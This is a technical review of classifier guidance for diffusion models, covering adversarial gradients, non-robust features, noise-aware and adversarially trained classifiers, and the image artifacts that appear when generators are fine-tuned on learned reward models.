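In *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*, Sahu, Banerjee and Wu work out what a classifier needs besides a low loss. They measure its accuracy by conditional KL, which is the KL divergence between the true label probabilities for an input and the classifier's, averaged over inputs. Cross-entropy equals this quantity plus a constant that no classifier can reduce, so lowering one lowers the other. The guidance error is the average of

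‖∇log p(y | x) − ∇log p̂(y | x)‖²

over noisy images x with the wanted label y, where p is the true probability and p̂ the classifier's.

The paper's counterexample is a version of the ripple. It multiplies the true probability of the wanted label by 1 + δ·sin(n·x₁), where x₁ is the first coordinate of the input, and rescales the other labels' probabilities so that the total stays at 1. It leaves out inputs where the true probability is close to 1. The conditional KL shrinks as δ does, while the error in the gradient is about δ·n·cos(n·x₁). As n grows, the KL vanishes whether δ is 1/n or 1/√n, but the guidance error stays constant in the first case and grows in proportion to n in the second.

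A simulation with 50-dimensional inputs and two labels showed this. With δ = 1/n, raising n from 10 to 1,000 reduced the KL from about 0.002 to 0.0000002, but the guidance error stayed at about 0.34. The correct gradient in this example has a mean squared length of about 0.18, so a sampler with no guidance would have had a smaller error. With δ = 1/√n, the guidance error rose from about 4 to about 300.

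The paper's positive result requires the classifier to be smooth. Its probabilities must have continuous second derivatives, and its gradient and total curvature (the sum of the second derivatives over all coordinates) must stay within limits that the true probabilities also obey. Those limits exist because noise blurs the true probabilities. For an image x with noise of variance σ², the correct guidance gradient is

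∇log p(y | x) = (λ/σ²)·(m(x, y) − m(x))

Here m(x) is the probability-weighted average of the clean images that could have produced x, and m(x, y) is the same average over only the clean images with label y. λ is the factor by which the noising process has shrunk the clean image. Pixel values have a limited range, so the two averages can't be very far apart, which limits how steep the gradient can be. This limit rises as the noise approaches zero.

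Under these conditions, a conditional KL of at most ε² guarantees that

guidance error ≤ C·ε·(d + logarithmic terms) / (σ²·P(y))

where C is a constant, d is the number of dimensions and P(y) is the share of the data with the wanted label. Apart from σ and P(y), the guidance error is therefore of order dε, up to logarithmic factors.

A small error in the classifier's log p can have a steep slope only if the error curves sharply, just as a car confined to a short stretch of road can go fast only if it can accelerate and brake hard. In one dimension, if the error never exceeds ε and its curvature never exceeds M, its squared slope is at most 2εM. The ripple 0.01·sin(10,000x) has a slope of up to 100 because its curvature reaches a million. If the curvature of an error that size were at most 1, its slope could not exceed 0.14. For small errors, KL grows with the square of the error in log p,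 so a KL of ε² corresponds to errors of about ε. The d appears because curvature adds up over the coordinates.

The dependence on ε can't be improved. To prove this, Sahu and colleagues take labels that are coin tosses unrelated to the input, so the correct guidance gradient is zero and any slope in the classifier's logit is error. Their classifier has the logit 2ε·sin(x/√ε). Its KL is of order ε² and its curvature stays below a fixed limit, but its squared slope is of order ε. When the bound is tight, the KL has to fall to a sixteenth of its value to halve the typical (root-mean-square) guidance error.

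The paper also bounds the effect on the finished samples. At a guidance scale of 1, ignoring the diffusion model's own errors, the KL divergence between the intended and actual output distributions is at most of order dε. For a scale s above 1, the bound contains the guidance error multiplied by s²/P(y)^s. With 1,000 equally common classes, that factor is 4 million at scale 2 and 10³² at scale 10. The factor is so large because strong guidance can concentrate on images that are rare among real ones, and an average over real images barely reflects how the classifier behaves on them. The actual error may grow much more slowly, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee at scales such as 10.

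Two further experiments are consistent with the theory. In one, the researchers fitted smooth classifiers to two Gaussian clusters in 50 dimensions, using 200 to 5,000 training examples. Both the KL and the guidance error fell as the number of examples grew. The other experiment used handwritten digits and two neural networks that differed only in their activation functions, which a network applies between layers. One network had smooth functions (GELU and tanh), and the other had functions with sharp corners (ReLU and Hardtanh). Their accuracies on noisy images were 86.7% and 86.1%, and their losses were 0.4013 and 0.4018. When each network guided a diffusion model, a third classifier recognized more of the digits generated with the smooth network, even though that network's gradients were shorter. This experiment is the most relevant to practice, but it covers only one pair of networks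 on an easy dataset, and a classifier rather than people assessed the results.

Real classifiers can break the theorem's assumptions in several ways. A network with ReLU activations has corners where its slope jumps, so it lacks the required second derivatives. Smooth activations fix that, but Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that typical deep networks may still violate the limits on how often steep gradients and strong curvature occur. The theorem also requires ε to be at most P(y)/√2. For 1,000 equally common classes, that means a conditional KL below 0.0000005, which is hard to achieve when the classifier has to label very noisy photographs.

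### Predictive features that people can't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that adversarial examples often exploit something the classifier has learned correctly. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to average zero over the data. With two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robust if that average stays above zero even after an adversary makes the worst small change allowed to each image. A useful feature that isn't robust is called non-robust. For example, a faint texture found in most photographs of goldfinches would be non-robust, because it helps to identify the bird but a tiny change can add or erase it.

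To show that such features exist, the researchers took training images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in 10 classes, and gave each a random new label. They altered each image slightly so that an ordinary classifier would assign it the new label. To a person, the images still showed dogs labelled "ship" and cats labelled "truck". A new network trained on these images reached good accuracy on normal, correctly labelled photographs. The visible content of the training images had nothing to do with their labels, so the network must have learned from the small alterations. Because the alterations helped it recognize real ships, they couldn't have been meaningless quirks of the original classifier.

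A harsher version relabels each class as a fixed other class, so that every dog gets the same wrong label. A network that relied on the visible features would then give wrong answers at test time. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated both versions, and in both the new network still learned something that carried over to normal photographs.

Another part of the original evidence has held up less well. Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set meant to contain only robust features, and reported that ordinary training on it produced a classifier that resisted attacks. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, their classifier was 2.0% accurate under a fairly strong attack, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained classifier. They found that the supposedly robust images still contained non-robust features.

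On this account, a gradient can be correct by the standard of Sahu and colleagues and still mislead. If a faint texture really does predict "goldfinch", the true probability p(y | x) depends on it too, so a correct gradient may add the texture. That gradient misleads only because the user wanted a visible bird. A perfect diffusion model would add the bird along with the texture, because the two occur together in real photographs, but an imperfect one may add the texture alone.

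These features may not always be invisible or meaningless. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) takes the common view that they are noise-like and meaningless to people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes dataset artifacts from small patterns that look meaningless on their own but are closely connected to visible features.

Yeats, Darwin and colleagues (2024), in *Do Counterfactual Examples Complicate Adversarial Training?*, used a diffusion model to look for an overlap. They used classifier-free guidance to turn a training image into a different class, while an extra term kept the result close to the original. This produced 200,000 images with small edits meant to change what the picture showed. Ordinary classifiers mostly recognized the new class, but adversarially trained ones often still gave the old label. The adversarially trained classifiers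 were also less confident about original images that needed only a small edit to change class. Yeats and colleagues conclude that training a classifier to ignore small changes makes it ignore some meaningful ones.

The weak point is their check that the edits were meaningful, which relied mainly on ordinary classifiers. Those classifiers might have been responding to the same patterns that people can't see. They also looked at the images, and report that the method sometimes failed on photographs of house numbers, one of their two datasets. The overlap is plausible, but a test with human raters would be stronger evidence.

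### Telling ripples from features

The two explanations lead to different predictions:

| Question | Ripples in one network | Imperceptible but predictive features |
|---|---|---|
| Do separately trained networks also give the altered image a high score? | Rarely | Often |
| Can a new network learn the real classes from such images? | No | Yes |
| Does making the classifier smoother help? | Yes | Not necessarily |
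| Does a lower loss help? | Yes, if the classifier is also smooth | No, because using the feature lowers the loss |

Both kinds of weakness exist. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite adversarial examples that Nakkiran constructed, from which a new network can't learn the real classes. Crawford and colleagues call such cases "adversarial bugs" and measured how common they are. They attacked one network, then showed the original and altered images to four copies trained from different random starting weights. If the copies' outputs barely changed, the attack had exploited a flaw peculiar to the first network. If the outputs changed as much as they would between real images of the two classes, the attack had altered features that all the networks used. A sizeable share of the successful attacks were bugs when only very small changes were allowed, but most used features when larger changes were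 allowed.

Bugs were also fragile. After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts, 95% of images from an ordinary attack kept the false label, compared with only 4% of the images designed not to fool the copies. Of the latter, 86% returned to the correct label. A diffusion sampler usually adds random noise at each step, which might also wipe out bugs and leave the features, but this experiment used finished photographs and didn't test that. Sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that favours networks whose loss stays low when their weights shift slightly, protected specifically against bugs, which fits the idea that bugs come from a lack of smoothness.

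The results on guided images are compatible with a mixture of flaws specific to one model and features learned from shared training data. CLIP guidance also inflated the score from a second CLIP model. Flaws specific to the first model can't explain this, but features that both learned from their shared training data could. The five-point gap that Dinh and colleagues found with outside classifiers may partly reflect errors specific to the guiding classifier, although worse images would also have produced it.

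## Does training the classifier on noise or on attacks fix the guidance?

Both kinds of training improve guidance, but neither fully stops it from fooling the classifier. Researchers call both kinds of classifier "robust", which makes their results easy to mix up. Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025) use the word in *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* for classifiers trained on images that contain the diffusion process's random noise. Kawar and colleagues use it for classifiers trained on images that an attack has altered to fool them. A classifier can be noise-aware, adversarially trained, both or neither. Dhariwal and Nichol's original classifier was only noise-aware.

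Random changes mostly cancel, while changes matched to a judge's weights add up, as in the example of the linear judge. A classifier can therefore learn to cope with a lot of noise and still be vulnerable to a small change matched to its weights.

### Guiding with a classifier that has never seen noise

Engineers often want to use a ready-made classifier, but most of these were trained only on clean photographs. Vaeth and colleagues trained such a classifier to recognize female faces in 64 × 64 pixel images, then tested it on noisy ones. Its accuracy fell to chance within the first 100 of 400 noising steps. When they used it for guidance without correction, its gradients pushed the sampling so far off course that it never recovered.

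The usual workaround is to show the classifier a prediction of the finished image. A noisy image x_t is a mixture √α·x_0 + σ·ε, where x_0 is the clean image, ε is random noise and σ² = 1 − α. The diffusion model predicts the noise, so the sampler can solve for the clean image:

x̂_0 = (x_t − σ·ε_θ(x_t)) / √α

Tweedie's formula estimates the clean image x̂_0 from the noisy image x_t by subtracting σ times the predicted noise and dividing by √α. With α = 0.64 and σ = 0.6, a pixel at 0.7 with predicted noise of 0.5 gives (0.7 − 0.3)/0.8 = 0.5. The classifier rates x̂_0, and backpropagation carries the gradient through the classifier and then the diffusion model to x_t. Researchers call this training-free guidance because nobody has to train a new classifier.

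The predicted image is an average of all the clean images that could have produced x_t, so it is blurry early in sampling. Correct guidance would average the classifier's ratings of those clean images. This method instead rates their average, which generally gives a different gradient.

Shen and colleagues explain why the method still drives the classifier's loss down. Under their assumptions, each gradient step cuts the loss by a fixed fraction, and late in sampling the denoising steps are too small to undo the cut. In their "indigo bird" runs, guided by the standard classifier ResNet-50, the loss swung up and down at first and then dropped quickly, even when the picture failed.

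Part of the problem comes from the diffusion model. In *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold*, Lee and Lee (2026) write the noisy image as t·x + (1 − t)·ε, with t running from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean image. If the network predicts the noise, solving for the clean image multiplies the network's error by (1 − t)/t, which is 9 at t = 0.1. A network that predicts the clean image directly avoids this multiplication.

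Lee and Lee compared a model that predicts clean images with one that predicts noise on 143 species of bird, using one classifier for guidance and another for evaluation. At settings where the evaluation classifier recognized about 26.6% of the images from either model, the FID against real photographs of the wanted species was 32.9 for the clean-image model and 38.1 for the noise model. The two models also differ in other ways (one works on pixels and the other on a compressed representation), so the prediction target may not explain the whole gap. Lee and Lee also surveyed 17 recent papers on training-free guidance and found that 15 reported no measure that would reveal when a classifier accepts unrealistic images.

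### What noise does to the gradient

Shen and colleagues prove that averaging a loss over noise limits how steep it can be. They replace the loss at each image with its average over Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ around that image. If the original loss is bounded by C, however jagged it is, the slope of the averaged loss can't exceed C·√(2/π)/σ, or about 0.8·C/σ. The averaged loss is therefore Lipschitz, and more noise makes it flatter.

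Averaging multiplies the small ripple 0.01·sin(10,000x) by e^(−(10,000σ)²/2). With σ = 0.001, the factor is e^−50, so the ripple and its slope of 100 practically vanish. The true logit in that example, 2x, doesn't change because it is a straight line.

But unlike averaging a classifier's outputs, training it on noisy images doesn't guarantee that it is smooth. Training pushes its outputs towards the correct probabilities for noisy images, which are smooth, but a classifier with a low loss can still have small, rapid variations in its outputs. The theorem of Sahu and colleagues therefore has to assume a smooth classifier.

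Averaging over noise also leaves some weaknesses in place. The linear judge's score is w·x, and its average over noise is still w·x, so every small matched change works as well as before. The bound on the slope does not rule out such changes either. Changing each of the 150,000 values in a colour image by 0.01 moves the image a distance of 0.01 × √150,000, or about 3.9. Even with σ = 1, the bound would allow the loss to change by about 3C, but a loss between 0 and C can change by at most C anyway. Near the end of sampling, when the sampler draws fine detail, σ is close to zero and the bound is even weaker. This may help explain how CLIP guidance in GLIDE could exploit a noise-aware judge.

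Shen and colleagues also made pictures using only the classifiers' gradients, without a diffusion model. They started from random backgrounds and followed each classifier's gradient for 1,000 steps towards "cock" or "goldfinch". The ResNet-50 trained on clean photographs produced nothing recognizable. A noise-aware classifier produced something that resembled the bird, and an adversarially trained one produced a much more vivid version. The researchers conclude that noise-aware classifiers still have adversarial gradients and would benefit from training on attacks as well. The pictures cover only two classes, and the researchers compared them by eye.

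### Averaging without retraining

Shen and colleagues propose random augmentation for people who want to keep a ready-made classifier. At each denoising step, the program makes 10 altered copies of the predicted clean image by shifting it, resizing it, changing its colours or cutting out patches. It then averages the classifier's gradients over the copies. Adding Gaussian noise to the copies instead would follow the theorem more closely, but an image has so many dimensions that a good average would take too many copies to be practical. Using 10 copies raised the time per denoising step only from 0.541 to 0.571 seconds, because the classifier is small compared with the diffusion model.

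With augmentation, the gradient pictures from the same ResNet-50 began to show the bird's colour and shape. The effect on finished images is harder to pin down. The researchers added augmentation to FreeDoM, an existing method of training-free guidance, and compared the results on faces and on ImageNet:

| Task | Measure | FreeDoM | With the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces from segmentation maps | FID (lower is better) | 38.65 | 33.31 |
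| Faces from sketches | FID | 52.18 | 41.26 |
| Faces from text | FID | 46.13 | 41.25 |
| ImageNet images from text | CLIP score (higher is better) | 25.9 | 27.7 |

They also changed the size of the guidance steps, so these figures don't show how much augmentation contributed. They computed the CLIP score with a larger CLIP model than the one that guided the images, to catch adversarial examples. This is sensible, but related CLIP models can share weaknesses.

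*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) provides separate evidence that augmentation helps. It optimized images directly against CLIP, and with 32 augmented views per step, even an ordinary CLIP model produced recognizable pictures. Adversarially trained CLIP models produced better ones, with much less fine-grained noise.

Vaeth and colleagues average over time instead. After switching to predicted clean images, they found that the classifier's gradient still changed more from one noise level to the next than a noise-aware classifier's did. So they replaced each new gradient g with a running average:

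v_new = 0.99·v_old + 0.01·g

Averaging the gradients strengthens directions that persist from step to step and cancels those that keep reversing. The average starts at zero, which also weakens guidance at the beginning. The weights on the gradients add up to only about 10% after 10 steps and 63% after 100. The weak start is deliberate, because the first predictions of the clean image are unreliable.

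The method restored guidance. On the 64 × 64 pixel faces, it reached a class FID (the distance to real images of the wanted class) of 13.9, better than the noise-aware classifier. In a test on an artificial dataset where each image shows one of three sports balls on a white background, class FID for baseballs fell from 155.2 without guidance to 18.5 with the method.

The share of images recognized as baseballs rose from 30% to 91%, but the same classifier guided the images and counted them, so the share would be just as high if guidance had fooled it. Class FID uses a separate network, so its fall is better evidence. Most of the unguided images showed the wrong ball, and it would be hard to lower class FID that much without drawing more baseballs.

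A third experiment, with 256 × 256 pixel faces, is less reassuring. The guiding classifier labelled more than 99% of the guided images female, and class FID improved by 7.5 points. But the researchers describe the male faces as only "slightly altered towards what the classifier believes are female features". Some of those images may have fooled the classifier, and finding out how many would require a test with people or an outside classifier.

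### Why training on attacks improves gradients

Changing an image to raise an ordinary classifier's score for some class usually gives a grainy version of the original. With an adversarially trained classifier, the same procedure gives an image that looks like the class. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) named this perceptually aligned gradients. They also found it in classifiers smoothed with random noise, so training on attacks isn't the only way to produce it. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) trained classifiers directly to have such gradients and found that this made them harder to attack.

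Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) offer an explanation in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* Ignoring unrealistic changes to an image and having realistic gradients are the same property of a classifier. Realistic images occupy a thin surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible images. A small change can move an image along the surface, for instance by darkening a goldfinch's wing, or off it, by adding static. A small random change u alters the classifier's output f by about u·∇f. The average squared change in output is therefore proportional to the squared length of the gradient, and the part caused by off-surface changes is proportional to the squared length of the gradient's off-surface part. If off-surface changes such as static account for 5% of that average, then the off-surface part of the gradient makes up 5% of its squared length.

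Training on attacks discourages sensitivity in every direction, so it isn't obvious why it should leave the classifier more sensitive to realistic ones. The suggested reason is that the classifier still needs sensitivity along the surface to tell real goldfinches from other real birds, but can become less sensitive to static without losing much accuracy. The support for this hypothesis is experimental. Across several training methods, classifiers that responded less to off-surface changes had gradients that looked more like a diffusion model's. Srinivas and colleagues also identify a regime of "excessive robustness", in which too much of this training reduces accuracy.

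### Training on attacked noisy images

A ready-made adversarially trained classifier has usually not seen diffusion noise either, so Kawar and colleagues trained one on both. For each training image, their program:

1. picks a random diffusion step and adds the noise for that step;
2. alters the noisy image to raise the classifier's loss, in up to seven gradient steps of length 0.083, keeping the total change within a length of 0.5;
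3. stops the attack as soon as the classifier gives the wrong label;
4. adjusts the classifier's weights so that it gives the altered image its correct label.

If x̃_t is the attacked noisy image, the training loss is the average of −log p(y | x̃_t, t) over images, noise and diffusion steps. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over the 49,152 values in a 128 × 128 pixel colour image, is about 0.002 per value. Stopping the attack early matters because an untrained classifier can't handle heavy noise and a full attack at once. At first it gets most images wrong without an attack, so it trains on them unattacked, and the attacks become harder as it improves.

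Training on attacks penalizes steep slopes. A small attack of length r raises the loss by roughly r times the length of the loss's gradient, so training makes that gradient smaller. A single ripple of height 0.01 could still remain, because exploiting it barely raises the loss, but training would penalize thousands of ripples whose effects add up.

The researchers compared the new classifier with Dhariwal and Nichol's, which was already noise-aware, on ImageNet at 128 × 128 pixels:

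| Measure | No guidance | Noise-aware only | Noise-aware and adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 5.91 | 2.97 | 2.85 |
| Precision | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Recall | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Training the classifier on attacks improves FID only modestly. Guidance with the older classifier lowered FID by 2.94, and training on attacks lowered it by a further 0.12. Ho and Salimans had already reached 2.4 at this resolution with classifier-free guidance, though with a different diffusion model. On CIFAR-10, the best FID improved only from 7.62 to 7.58, compared with 7.67 without guidance.

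The newer classifier's recall was lower because it was used with stronger guidance, which reduces variety. Each classifier ran at the guidance scale that gave it the best FID, which was 0.5 for the older one and 1 for the newer one. When both used a scale of 1, the newer one had higher recall (0.56 against 0.53) and precision (0.82 against 0.80).

People also preferred the new images. In a survey of 200 pairs, with about 25 raters per pair, the adversarially trained classifier's image won 61.5% of pairs and the older classifier's won 31.5%. An image won a pair if more than half of the raters who chose a side picked it, so even a narrow majority counted as a win. Raters favoured the new classifier's image in 40.4% of the 5,018 individual answers and the older one's in 32.4%, and saw no difference in the rest. Excluding the answers that saw no difference, the new classifier's share was about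 55%.

Some of this preference may come from the guidance scale. The survey asked which image was more realistic and better aligned with the description, and stronger guidance can make the class easier to recognize. The results show that guidance from the new classifier produces somewhat better images than guidance from the old one, each at its best setting. They don't show how often either classifier scored an image too highly, because the study didn't test the images with outside classifiers.

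### When the classifier can't be replaced

Sometimes the goal is to study a particular classifier, so it can't be replaced with one that gives better guidance. A counterfactual explanation, for example, is an edited photograph that shows what would have to change for a given classifier to switch its label, such as from "chimpanzee" to "gorilla".

Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, tried to make such edits by guiding a diffusion model with an ordinary classifier. In one attempt to turn a ladybird into a weevil, the classifier's confidence reached 99% with hardly any visible change to the image. Giving the classifier the predicted clean image did not prevent this.

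Their remedy, cone projection, uses a second, adversarially trained classifier. At each step the program calculates both classifiers' gradients. If the angle between them is at most 30°, it follows the second classifier's gradient. Otherwise it follows the direction closest to that gradient within a cone of 30° around the ordinary classifier's gradient. For example, if the ordinary gradient points east and the second points north, the step goes 30° north of east and raises the ordinary classifier's score at cos 30°, or 87%, of the rate of an equally long step due east.

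In this example, most of the step still follows the ordinary gradient. The northward part presumably adds visible features that the diffusion model can develop, while denoising removes much of the rest. With cone projection, edits for three modern classifiers showed clear features of the new class.

The only evidence for the cone itself is example images. In a user study, 20 participants found the edits meaningful in 62.0% of cases, compared with 48.4% for a method that changed pixels without a diffusion model. But that comparison used an adversarially trained classifier without the cone. The cone also makes the explanations harder to interpret, because a feature in the edited image might reflect the second classifier more than the one under study.

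*DocVCE* (2025), which explains classifiers of scanned documents, avoids the second classifier. It compares the ordinary gradient, patch by patch, with the gradient of the diffusion model's own implicit classifier, and deletes patches where the angle between them is too large. This removes the need for adversarial training but requires a diffusion model trained with labels.

*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) replaced the ordinary classifier in an existing guidance method with an adversarially trained one. All the metrics improved, but FID and another standard measure of image similarity improved only slightly. The large gains were on "robust" versions of these metrics, which may favour images made with an adversarially trained network. The paper's own method, which restricts the whole path of the edit, did better still.

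### Costs and alternatives

A noise-aware classifier must be trained separately for each diffusion process, and again whenever the labels change. Training on attacks with seven steps can take up to eight times the computation, because each step can add another forward and backward pass through the classifier to every ordinary one. Adversarially trained classifiers are also less accurate on ordinary photographs. Using a ready-made classifier on predicted clean images avoids this training but takes much more memory during sampling, because the gradient has to pass through the diffusion model at every step.

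*Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024) extends the idea from image classifiers to CLIP. The method alters each picture so that it matches its caption less well, then trains CLIP to restore the match. This makes CLIP's gradients useful for generating images from text.

The newest example suggests that an adversarially trained classifier is still not the best source of corrections. In *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching*, Bojan, Sellam and colleagues (2026) work with flow matching, a relative of diffusion in which a network moves noise smoothly towards an image. Running real images backwards through the network gives paths that lead to real images. They trained a classifier to tell points on these paths from points on the generator's usual paths, and used its gradient to nudge new images towards the first kind. When they left attacks out of the training, the gradients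 became unstable and extra corrections helped only inconsistently.

When the classifier's training included attacks, one correction lowered FID on CIFAR-10 from 4.34 to 3.57. A denoising network trained on the same backward paths, without a classifier, reached 3.45 with one correction. It needed one network evaluation per correction, while the classifier needed two. For the larger ImageNet experiment, Bojan and colleagues used only the denoising network.

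## What happens when an image generator is trained on a reward model?

Guidance pushes one image at a time towards a high score. Engineers can instead train the generator's weights to raise the judge's score, but then whatever the judge overrates can appear in every image the generator makes. People often prefer the trained generator's images to the original's. But training for too long tends to produce garish colours, a few repeated styles, empty backgrounds and malformed objects, whether or not the training uses the judge's gradient. Several remedies reduce these faults, though most of the evidence for them comes from other learned judges rather than people.

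### Two ways to train on a score

A finished image x depends on the starting noise and on the generator's weights, θ. If the judge is a neural network, the chain rule gives the effect of the weights on its score r:

∇_θ r = (∂x/∂θ)ᵀ ∇_x r

The last factor is the judge's input gradient. Adversarial attacks also follow this gradient, but they change the pixels, whereas training changes the generator's weights.

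*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) introduced DRaFT, which backpropagates through the whole sampling process. This takes a lot of memory, so the DRaFT-K variant backpropagates through only the last K denoising steps. ReFL, from *ImageReward* (2023), runs the sampler without gradients to a randomly chosen late step, predicts the finished image directly from there, and backpropagates through that prediction.

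Reinforcement learning needs only the value of the score. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced DDPO, which treats each denoising step as a decision. The sampler draws each slightly cleaner image x_{t−1} from a known distribution, so the program can calculate how probable the draw was. DDPO then changes the weights in the direction given by the average of

r(x_0) · Σ_t ∇_θ log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t)

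Training an image generator on a reward model makes the steps that led to high-scoring images more likely. One such method, Flow-GRPO, generates a group of images for each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average.

With reinforcement learning, the score can also come from an ordinary program, such as one that counts the objects a detector finds. Backpropagation can't use such a score directly. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that engineers would first have to train a network to imitate the score, even if the original was accurate. That would add a learned judge with its own weaknesses.

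Four learned judges are especially common. HPS and PickScore are versions of CLIP fine-tuned on people's choices between images. ImageReward builds on BLIP, another network that relates images to text, and learned from 137,000 expert comparisons. The usual aesthetic predictor is a small network that rates an image from its CLIP features. Three of the four therefore rely on CLIP and may share weaknesses.

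### What goes wrong in the images

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained one generator separately with four rewards to compare the failures. The generator, Janus-Pro, builds an image from a sequence of tokens and isn't a diffusion model. The rewards were:

- HPS;
- Grounding DINO, an object detector used to check that the objects in the prompt are there;
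- ORM, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt;
- HPS and Grounding DINO together.

The researchers tracked eight automatic scores over about 3,000 steps of training. Each generator improved mainly on scores that resembled its own reward. Training on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score, but the images matched their prompts less well, and the scores began to collapse shortly after step 1,200. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM made images match their prompts better but lowered the preference and aesthetic scores. PickScore did not rise consistently under any reward.

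The flaws in the images also varied with the reward. HPS led to vivid, oversaturated pictures, and adding Grounding DINO didn't fix this. Grounding DINO and ORM, each used alone, led to plain, less varied scenes with the requested object in the middle. All four rewards left structural errors, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

To see whether judges notice such errors, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. People had labelled one image in each pair as free of artifacts and the other as containing them. A judge earned a point for scoring the clean image higher and half a point for a tie:

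| Judge | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

HPS scored the unflawed image higher only slightly more often than chance, and the aesthetic predictor usually scored the flawed image higher. Grounding DINO and ORM mostly gave both images the same score, so a generator could draw a third arm without lowering its score.

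ArtifactReward, the paper's remedy, scores an image by the probability that an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answers "no" when asked whether the image contains unrealistic artifacts. The model's weights stay fixed while a program repeatedly rewrites the question based on the examples the model got wrong, keeping the versions that best separate clean images from flawed ones. About 200 labelled images are enough for this process.

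The researchers then trained new generators with ArtifactReward added to each reward, and GPT-4o rated the images for realism from 0 to 1:

| Training reward | Small Janus-Pro | Small, with ArtifactReward | Large Janus-Pro | Large, with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 0.36 | – | 0.55 | – |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
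| ORM | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

Adding ArtifactReward improved realism every time. It sometimes lowered the beauty rating, for instance from 0.65 to 0.58 for the large generator trained on HPS, probably because the colours were less exaggerated.

Every reward made the small generator more realistic than it had been before training, so some of its malformed objects may be faults it already had that training didn't remove. The clearest case of exploitation is the large generator trained on HPS alone, which became less realistic as its HPS score rose. However, the realism judgments came from GPT-4o, which is also a learned judge, and the study included no human comparison of the trained generators.

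*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) takes a similar approach, with separate checks for known failures. One check looks for garbled text that the prompt didn't ask for, which some reward models encourage. When a failure is hard to recognize in a single image, its check compares the image with one the original generator made for the same prompt. These checks can only cover failures that somebody has already noticed.

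Diffusion models fail in similar ways. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) reports that training on preference judges led to recurring styles, colours and templates. Models trained on GenEval, an automatic check of object counts, colours and positions, often left out the background but still drew the requested objects correctly. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that rewarding legible text produced noisy pictures with blurred backgrounds.

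The stage of denoising may matter as well. *Do Less, Achieve More* (Yan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that the image's structure is fixed by the late steps, so further training mostly exaggerates contrast and fine detail. Its method therefore stops training on late steps once the score levels off. *Explore or Converge?* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also treats the late steps differently, giving them the goal of settling stably. At the same aesthetic score, its method's images did better than those of other methods on measures of fidelity and diversity. Comparing methods at the same score is a good way to test for exploitation because a method can't look better just by optimizing less.

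### Do direct gradients make exploitation worse?

In *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) hypothesize that they do. The team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward with five methods, using the same 1.5 million prompts, and asked people to compare the images. Two of the methods that don't use the judge's gradient are simpler than full reinforcement learning. RAFT trains the generator on its own highest-scoring images, and reward weighting gives high-scoring images more influence on an ordinary training loss.

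| Method | Uses the judge's gradient | ImageReward | Aesthetic score | Rank with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 0.170 | 5.783 | – |
| ReFL | Yes | 1.290 | 5.845 | 4 |
| DRaFT | Yes | 0.818 | 5.645 | 3 |
| RAFT | No | 0.338 | 5.881 | 5 |
| Reward weighting | No | 0.438 | 5.821 | 2 |
| Reinforcement learning | No | 0.845 | 5.918 | 1 |

ReFL got by far the highest score from the judge, but people ranked it fourth, and its images often had too much detail and high-frequency noise. DRaFT and reinforcement learning make a more useful comparison because they reached nearly the same ImageReward score, yet people preferred the images from reinforcement learning. People also preferred those images to the original model's 80.3% of the time.

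This supports the hypothesis but doesn't isolate the effect of the gradient. The researchers' own reinforcement learning objective also included the original diffusion loss to prevent over-optimization. RAFT doesn't use the judge's gradient, but it came last because its training became unstable. A fair test would give reinforcement learning and backpropagation the same safeguards and compare them at several matched scores. *ReDiF* (2025) comes closer, using the same reward, starting model and budget for both, but its backpropagation runs also used a sampler without random noise and a shortened backward pass.

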